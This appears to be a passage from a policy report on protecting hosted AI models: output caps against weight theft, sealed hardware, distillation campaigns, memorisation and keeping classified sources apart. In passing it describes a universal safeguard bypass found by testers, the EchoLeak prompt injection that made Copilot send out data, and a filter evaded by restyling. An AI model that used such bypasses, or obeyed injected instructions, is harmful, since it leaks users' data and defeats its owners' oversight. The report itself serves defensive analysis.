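Limiting outgoing data is promising because weights are very large and answers are small. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. If a model picks each token from about 131,000 (2^17) possibilities, a token can carry 17 bits of information. A site that sends out a billion tokens a day sends about 2.1 gigabytes, and a thief who used all of that capacity would need about 470 days to copy the weights. With a cap of ten million tokens a day,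 it would take about 129 years.

| Tokens leaving the site each day | Full file (1 terabyte) | File compressed to half | File compressed to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 11 hours | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 billion | 470 days | 235 days | 47 days |
| 10 million | 129 years | 64 years | 13 years |

Compressing the file to half its size might do little damage to the model. Compressing it to a tenth would leave less than one bit per parameter and probably damage the model badly, although a thief with enough computing power could retrain the model to recover some of the lost performance.

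In other respects, the table underestimates how long a theft would take. It assumes that every outgoing token carries stolen data, in which case users would get gibberish and complain at once. A thief who hid one bit in each token of normal-looking text would need about 22 years at a billion tokens a day, even if no other defence slowed the theft. The stolen model would also be out of date by the time a 470-day theft was complete. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so the thief could probably have downloaded a better model for free before then.

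The calculation also assumes that the weights could leave only through the model's answers and that the cap works. The cap would have to cover backups, software logs and maintenance connections, and run on equipment that an intruder in the main system cannot reconfigure. It would not stop someone from walking out with a disk. A disloyal employee could carry a model out in a briefcase, which is how OpenAI's representative brought o3 into Los Alamos.

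A strict cap on the tokens leaving the site is practical only for a small service. Ten million tokens a day would give 1,000 analysts about 7,500 words each, which is plenty for questions and answers but too little for teams whose agents write software all day, unless most of that output stayed inside the guarded site. A consumer service with hundreds of millions of users could well send out a trillion tokens a day, and a cap that high would give almost no protection. Government models with a few thousand users are therefore much better suited to this defence than products like Fable. Even for them, a cap does not prevent distillation, because that requires only the model's answers.

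### What users lose without the weights

Even if the host can prevent misuse and theft, some users may need more than a hosted service. Shevlane expected the objection that hosting concentrates power in developers, and replied that publishing a model gives people the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it. Allies could gain such a say through a shared body that hosts models from several developers and sets common rules for access, an arrangement Shevlane compared to the code-sharing website GitHub. A say in the rules would not help a user who cannot reach the host, or who needs to do something the host does not offer.

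A warship that must keep radio silence cannot query a model in a data centre on shore. It needs a copy on board, but a sealed copy, from which the crew cannot extract the weights, would be enough.

A sealed processor contains a secret key installed by its manufacturer. When the machine starts, the processor computes a short fingerprint of the software it is loading and signs that fingerprint with the key. The model's owner compares it with the fingerprint of the approved software and, if they match, releases the code that decrypts the weights. The decrypted weights then exist only in a protected part of the machine that even the machine's administrator cannot read. If the machine is on a ship, the owner could complete this exchange in port and keep the code valid for the whole voyage.

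Sealed hardware protects well against a remote intruder or a careless technician, but poorly against an allied government that has the machine and is determined to open it. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device that cost less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from the sealed modes of Intel and AMD processors. Shevlane had already called controlling a model on the user's own machine "an uphill struggle" before this attack. The owner also cannot monitor how the crew uses the model at sea.

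**Further training.** A Finnish ministry might want to train a model on its own archive. A host can offer this remotely and vet the proposed changes, but the ministry then has to send the host its archive. Sealed hardware in Helsinki would keep both the archive and the weights private, if the approved software included a training program. The owner would still need to ensure that this software tested the adapted model's safeguards before running the model.

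Owners could instead remove the dangerous knowledge before handing over a copy. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had tried this by filtering the training data. The filtering worked and did little damage to other abilities, but further training might undo it, so an owner should not assume that a weakened copy will stay weak once a user can train it freely. A ministry that wants to rebuild the model, or use it as the starting point for a successor, needs the weights.

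AISI's work shows that outside testers can learn a great deal about a hosted model, especially with its filters off. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers built an automated system that refined a weak bypass into a universal one, which the company then used to improve its defences. But testers depend on the model's owner for access. eWeek reported that Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests after the August exercise. According to RUSI, some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have received. RUSI also expects testers to need deeper access as models become more sophisticated.

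A researcher may need to study a model's internal workings to find behaviour that its developer has hidden. Shevlane suggested that the researcher could send the developer an analysis program, and the developer could run it and return the results. The researcher would have to trust that the developer ran it on the right model, though sealed hardware could reduce that doubt by signing a fingerprint of the weights it loaded. A researcher who already knows what to measure can therefore manage without the weights, but one who wants to try many ideas, including retraining the model to see whether a hidden behaviour emerges, would work far better with them.

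Sealed hardware can also keep the user's questions secret from the host. The user's computer checks the signed fingerprint and then encrypts each question so that only the sealed processor can read it. This secrecy conflicts with the logging and review that make hosting safe. The owner could put its filter inside the sealed hardware and receive only an alarm when the filter flags an exchange, but its staff could not then read the exchange to check whether the alarm was false.

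The host would also still know when and how much its customers used the model. If a defence ministry that normally sends 200 questions a day sent 20,000 one night, the host would learn that something was happening without reading any of them. A copy installed on the ministry's own network hides the timing and amount of use as well, and the ministry can use it without being able to read the weights.

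## What a model's answers can give away

A host can limit outgoing data so tightly that stealing the weights would take decades, but a useful model still has to send out answers. Someone who collects enough of them can train another model to do some of the same work. If the model has learned from secret documents, an answer may also reveal something the user has no right to know. Copying is a risk for any hosted model, while leaked secrets are mainly a risk for models that governments train on their own files. Almost all the public evidence about such leaks comes from commercial and research models.

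### How one model learns from another

In distillation, the copier sends a list of questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the replies. It then trains its own model, the student, on the pairs of questions and replies. At each point in a reply, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more likely. After enough pairs, the student gives answers similar to the teacher's, even to questions that were never on the list. The copier can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts, then use reinforcement learning to make the better ones more likely.

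Developers do this legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own models.

Replies that show their reasoning help a copier much more than bare answers do. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Meta model, Llama-3.2-3B, on school mathematics. The model solved 3.4% of the test problems after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on reasoning written by GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Part of this gain came from learning to use an ability the model already had, since Meta's own instruction-tuned version solves about 78%. On a harder set of problems, training on reasoning raised the score from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

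### What American developers disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests against Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

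The later figures are much larger. The table lists those that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives for five companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Reasoning |
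| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure given | Reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | Reasoning, later cyber skills |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | Coding and general conversations |

Two more companies used intermediaries. SenseTime bought transcripts that resellers had saved from other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company. Blocking a company's accounts therefore does not stop it from buying answers that someone else obtained.

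The counts in the table are higher than the number of training examples. Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work. As far as Anthropic could establish, Moonshot saved only some of those exchanges. One request that DeepSeek forwarded contained live credentials for a Russian government database, so those credentials reached an American company.

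American security agencies went further that month in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named six companies, including StepFun, which is not on Anthropic's list, and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. Some of the advisory's details are hard to accept. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the two came out in August and September 2025.

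The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was online for three days in June and again from 1 July, and experts were already arguing about Kimi K3 on 23 July. That left time for Moonshot to use Fable's answers late in training, but hardly to build the model on them. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers thought earlier American claims lacked evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September.

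*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported an earlier accusation in June. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by then. The article quoted Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder". China's Commerce Ministry gave the fullest official reply. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a ministry spokesperson called the advisory groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the advisory.

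The ministry is right about the technique, but that does not answer the charge about fake accounts. Anthropic has fairly detailed evidence that the answers were collected, and traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. The evidence on how much the copied answers helped is much weaker, because none of these disclosures measures how good the Chinese models would have been without them.

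### How much ability the answers carry

Public experiments suggest that a model can gain a lot from training on a small number of another model's answers. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) collected a Google model's reasoning on about 59,000 questions and trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on the best 1,000. The Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem American mathematics contest, rose from 27% to 50%. DeepSeek trained a closely related Qwen model on about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model and reached 73%. The comparison is rough because the examples came from different models, but training on 1,000 examples produced about half the gain of training on 800,000.

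An office of 60 people who each ask 50 questions a day would collect 59,000 answers in about 20 working days. At its reported peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba would have collected 800,000 in under seven hours. A volume limit can therefore stop a campaign like Alibaba's, but not someone with a narrow aim who copies slowly through an account that looks normal.

The gains may also be narrow. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training with answers from GPT-5.2 raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a mathematics contest from 24% to 65%, but raised its scores on three tests of other skills by less than two points each. The experiment switched off the Qwen model's reasoning mode. With that mode on, the model scores about 74% on the same contest, according to Qwen.

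*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) separated the teacher's contribution more carefully. A student model that consulted a stronger teacher during training later scored 59.8 on long tasks without help, while one trained only on its own successes scored 52.1. The teacher therefore added about eight points, which is a useful gain but left the student far from being a copy of the teacher.

How much a student model gains can also depend on its size. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested a method with which a student with 0.6 billion parameters gained 4.3 points on olympiad mathematics, one with 4 billion gained nothing, and one with 8 billion lost one point, though the larger students still had plenty of room to improve. But the method matches the teacher's probabilities, which hosted services usually hide, so the result is only indirect evidence about copying from answers.

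Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If general reasoning transfers this well, an owner cannot keep a model's hacking ability from being copied just by having the model refuse questions about hacking. The published experiments suggest that reasoning does not transfer this well, but they used distilled models far smaller than those Alibaba or Moonshot trains, and a larger model may apply what it learns more widely.

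Restricting access seems to prevent direct copying. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. But by the end of September Anthropic was warning that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, according to Ruberry. Restricting access to Mythos had not stopped Zhipu from nearly matching it, whether by copying weaker models or through its own research.

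### What the defences cost honest users

The simplest defence is to show users less of the model's reasoning, as Claude now does by giving them a summary. In *The Distillation Game*, summaries still helped the student model, though less than full reasoning did. Summaries also make it harder for honest users to check the model's reasoning. An intelligence analyst who wants to check a model's conclusion that a radar has moved sees only an outline of the argument.

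Owners can also make answers less useful for copying a model, and NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering replies to suspected copiers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) tested antidistillation sampling, a method that changes the wording of a model's answers so that another model trained on them learns badly. The simulated copier needed answers to 5,231 questions and could make up to four times as many requests, repeating questions until it got a useful reply. The extra requests helped the copier when the alteration was weak but made almost no difference when it was strong. A stronger alteration also makes the answers less accurate, so an owner could not reasonably apply it to every user.

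Altering only suspected copiers' answers works if the owner can tell copiers from honest users. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to copiers, and a detector catches 99% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. It would flag 99 copiers and 999 honest accounts, so about ten of every eleven users who got altered answers would be honest.

An allied cyber agency that scans thousands of programs is likely to be mistaken for a copier, because it sends the repetitive, narrow, high-volume requests that Anthropic treats as signs of copying. If the model's owner responded by secretly altering answers, the agency could install a faulty patch. The owner of a government model with a few hundred known customers would do better to phone the agency and ask what it is doing.

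### How a model remembers its training data

Training on a text makes the model more likely to produce that text. Usually one document has a tiny effect, and the model keeps only general patterns. But if a passage recurs often, or contains something distinctive such as a telephone number, the model may be able to repeat it word for word. Researchers call this memorisation.

Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that a model's answers can reveal text from its training data. They generated hundreds of thousands of passages with OpenAI's GPT-2, picked 1,800 that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 were in the training data. Some contained names and phone numbers. Later work found that larger models memorise more, as do models that see the same text repeatedly. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*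 (2023), Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT after spending about $200 on requests.

Safeguards have not reliably stopped models from reproducing their training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to extract the first Harry Potter novel from four commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 77% and 70% of it without a safeguard bypass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 96% after a bypass, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after 4%. Newer models have replaced all four, so the results are a poor guide to current safeguards, but they show how much exact text a model's weights can hold.

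A model is less likely to memorise a secret report, which an agency may file only once, than a famous novel that appears all over the internet. But agencies quote and summarise one another's reports, so the most important sentences may appear dozens of times in an archive. An attacker who knows the standard layout of such reports would also know roughly how to start a prompt.

Developers can reduce memorisation by adding noise during training, so that no single passage has much effect on the model. Google did this with VaultGemma, a small model it released in September 2025, and detected no memorised text. But the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The method guarantees protection only for individual passages of about 1,000 tokens, so the guarantee does not cover a secret that many reports repeat.

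A model can give away a secret that appears in none of its training documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and the model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris. This kind of inference was unreliable on harder problems, but a model trained on an archive with a secret base's name removed could still identify the base from flight times left in the archive. American secrecy rules address this danger in documents by letting officials classify a collection of unclassified facts that together reveal something more.

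### One US-only report and one shared with Britain

Suppose an American agency trains a model on two secret reports about a foreign submarine. Report A, marked NOFORN, comes from a spy in the shipyard and gives the sailing date as 14 May. Report B, marked REL TO USA, GBR, describes a satellite photograph of the submarine in dock with its repairs nearly finished. A British major on an American base, who has the right clearance and needs the information, asks the model about the submarine.

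| The major's question | The model's answer | May the major see it? |
|---|---|---|
| How far along are the repairs? | Nearly finished, according to a photograph | Yes, because it comes from report B |
| When will the submarine sail? | On 14 May | No, because it comes from report A |
| Roughly when could it sail? | Probably by the middle of May | Only if an analyst could reach that estimate from report B alone |
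| Does the United States have a source in the shipyard? | A refusal | Yes, but the refusal may confirm the source unless the model refuses all such questions |

The third answer is the difficult one because neither the major nor the model can reliably determine whether report A influenced it. The answer names no source and gives no exact date, but report A may be why it says "the middle of May" rather than "sometime this spring".

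Anyone who writes a new document from classified sources must carry over the sources' markings and put their name on the result. If an American analyst combined both reports, the new document would be marked NOFORN overall. Each paragraph would keep its own marking, so the agency could still give the major the paragraph on the photograph. The agency would need consent from the agency that produced report A to release anything from that report.

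These rules assume that a person is responsible for the marking. Software can suggest one, but an American analyst who pastes an answer into a report has to decide whether the suggestion is right. When the answer goes straight to the major's screen, nobody makes that decision, so whoever gave the major an account has in effect made it in advance for every answer. Nobody can list which reports shaped a trained model's answer, so the only safe course is to treat everything this model produces as NOFORN, which means the major cannot use it at all.

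### Four ways to keep the sources apart

**Separate models.** The agency could train one model on everything and another only on material that Britain may see. The British version cannot reveal report A because report A was not in its training data, which is the strongest protection available. But with four partner countries there are 16 possible combinations of countries that may see a report, so the agency would have to limit itself to a few broad groups. If someone gave a report the wrong marking, the agency would have to retrain the model. And since American analysts often mark material NOFORN out of caution, the British version's training data would leave out some material that Britain could safely see.

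**Documents fetched under each user's permissions.** Here the model learns nothing secret in training. When the major asks a question, a search system finds relevant documents that the major is allowed to read, and the model answers from those. The system can list its sources and carry over their markings, and an official can correct a wrong marking in minutes. But the model does not learn patterns from the whole archive, such as how a navy usually behaves before a deployment.

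This design fails when the permission checks fail. In early 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a bug had let its Copilot assistant summarise emails marked confidential, despite rules meant to exclude them. EchoLeak, an attack that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, used hidden instructions in an email to make Copilot send out data from the user's other files. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no customers it had affected. Sending data out of a classified network would be harder, but a planted document could still distort the model's answers.

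*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman et al., 2025) describes a shared base model with small sets of extra weights trained on each restricted collection. The service loads only the sets that match a user's permissions. If a user has access to several collections, the service can merge the sets for those collections or use one trained on the combined material. The researchers compared the model's behavior with and without the right permission on five public datasets, including news and medical questions, and reported that the sets of weights enforced the intended separation, though public data is an easier test than an archive whose reports quote each other.

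Adding permissions to a model that has already been trained on the secrets is less promising. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge from general abilities without damaging the model, so it proposes steering the model's internal calculations towards answers the user is allowed to see. *Permit* (2026) also intervenes in a model's internal representations. But the secret remains in the weights, so a user who defeats the steering may still reach it. For the British major, a component never trained on report A is much safer.

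**Review before release.** A person or a filter can check each answer before the major sees it. If 1,000 users each ask 50 questions a day and each answer takes two minutes to check, human review needs over 200 full-time staff. Filters are fast but easier to fool. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact copy of the training text, then got around it by asking for small changes of style. A filter that looks for the words of report A would also miss "the middle of May".

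Fetching documents is the best starting point for most allied use because it is the only one of these designs that shows which sources an answer came from. A component trained on releasable reports could supply some of the missing background. Human reviewers could then concentrate on the few answers from NOFORN sources that an American analyst wants to share.

### Plans to train on classified data

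In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for military work. In March 2026, a defence official told MIT Technology Review about the Pentagon's plans to train models on classified data. Until then, models on classified networks had read secret material but had not been trained on it. According to beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, which quotes the MIT Technology Review article, the department was discussing secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models. The article warned that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become "embedded into the models themselves".

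Training would take place in accredited data centres that hold a copy of the model alongside the data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* connects the plan to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's aim of an "AI-first" fighting force.

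These reports do not establish whether training has begun, what material the models would learn from, or whether the Pentagon would separate NOFORN material from material that allies may see. The Pentagon would have to decide on that separation before training because it could not reliably remove the NOFORN material afterwards. Ownership of the data also does not settle who would own the trained weights. A company that kept a copy of the weights would also hold any secrets the model had memorised.
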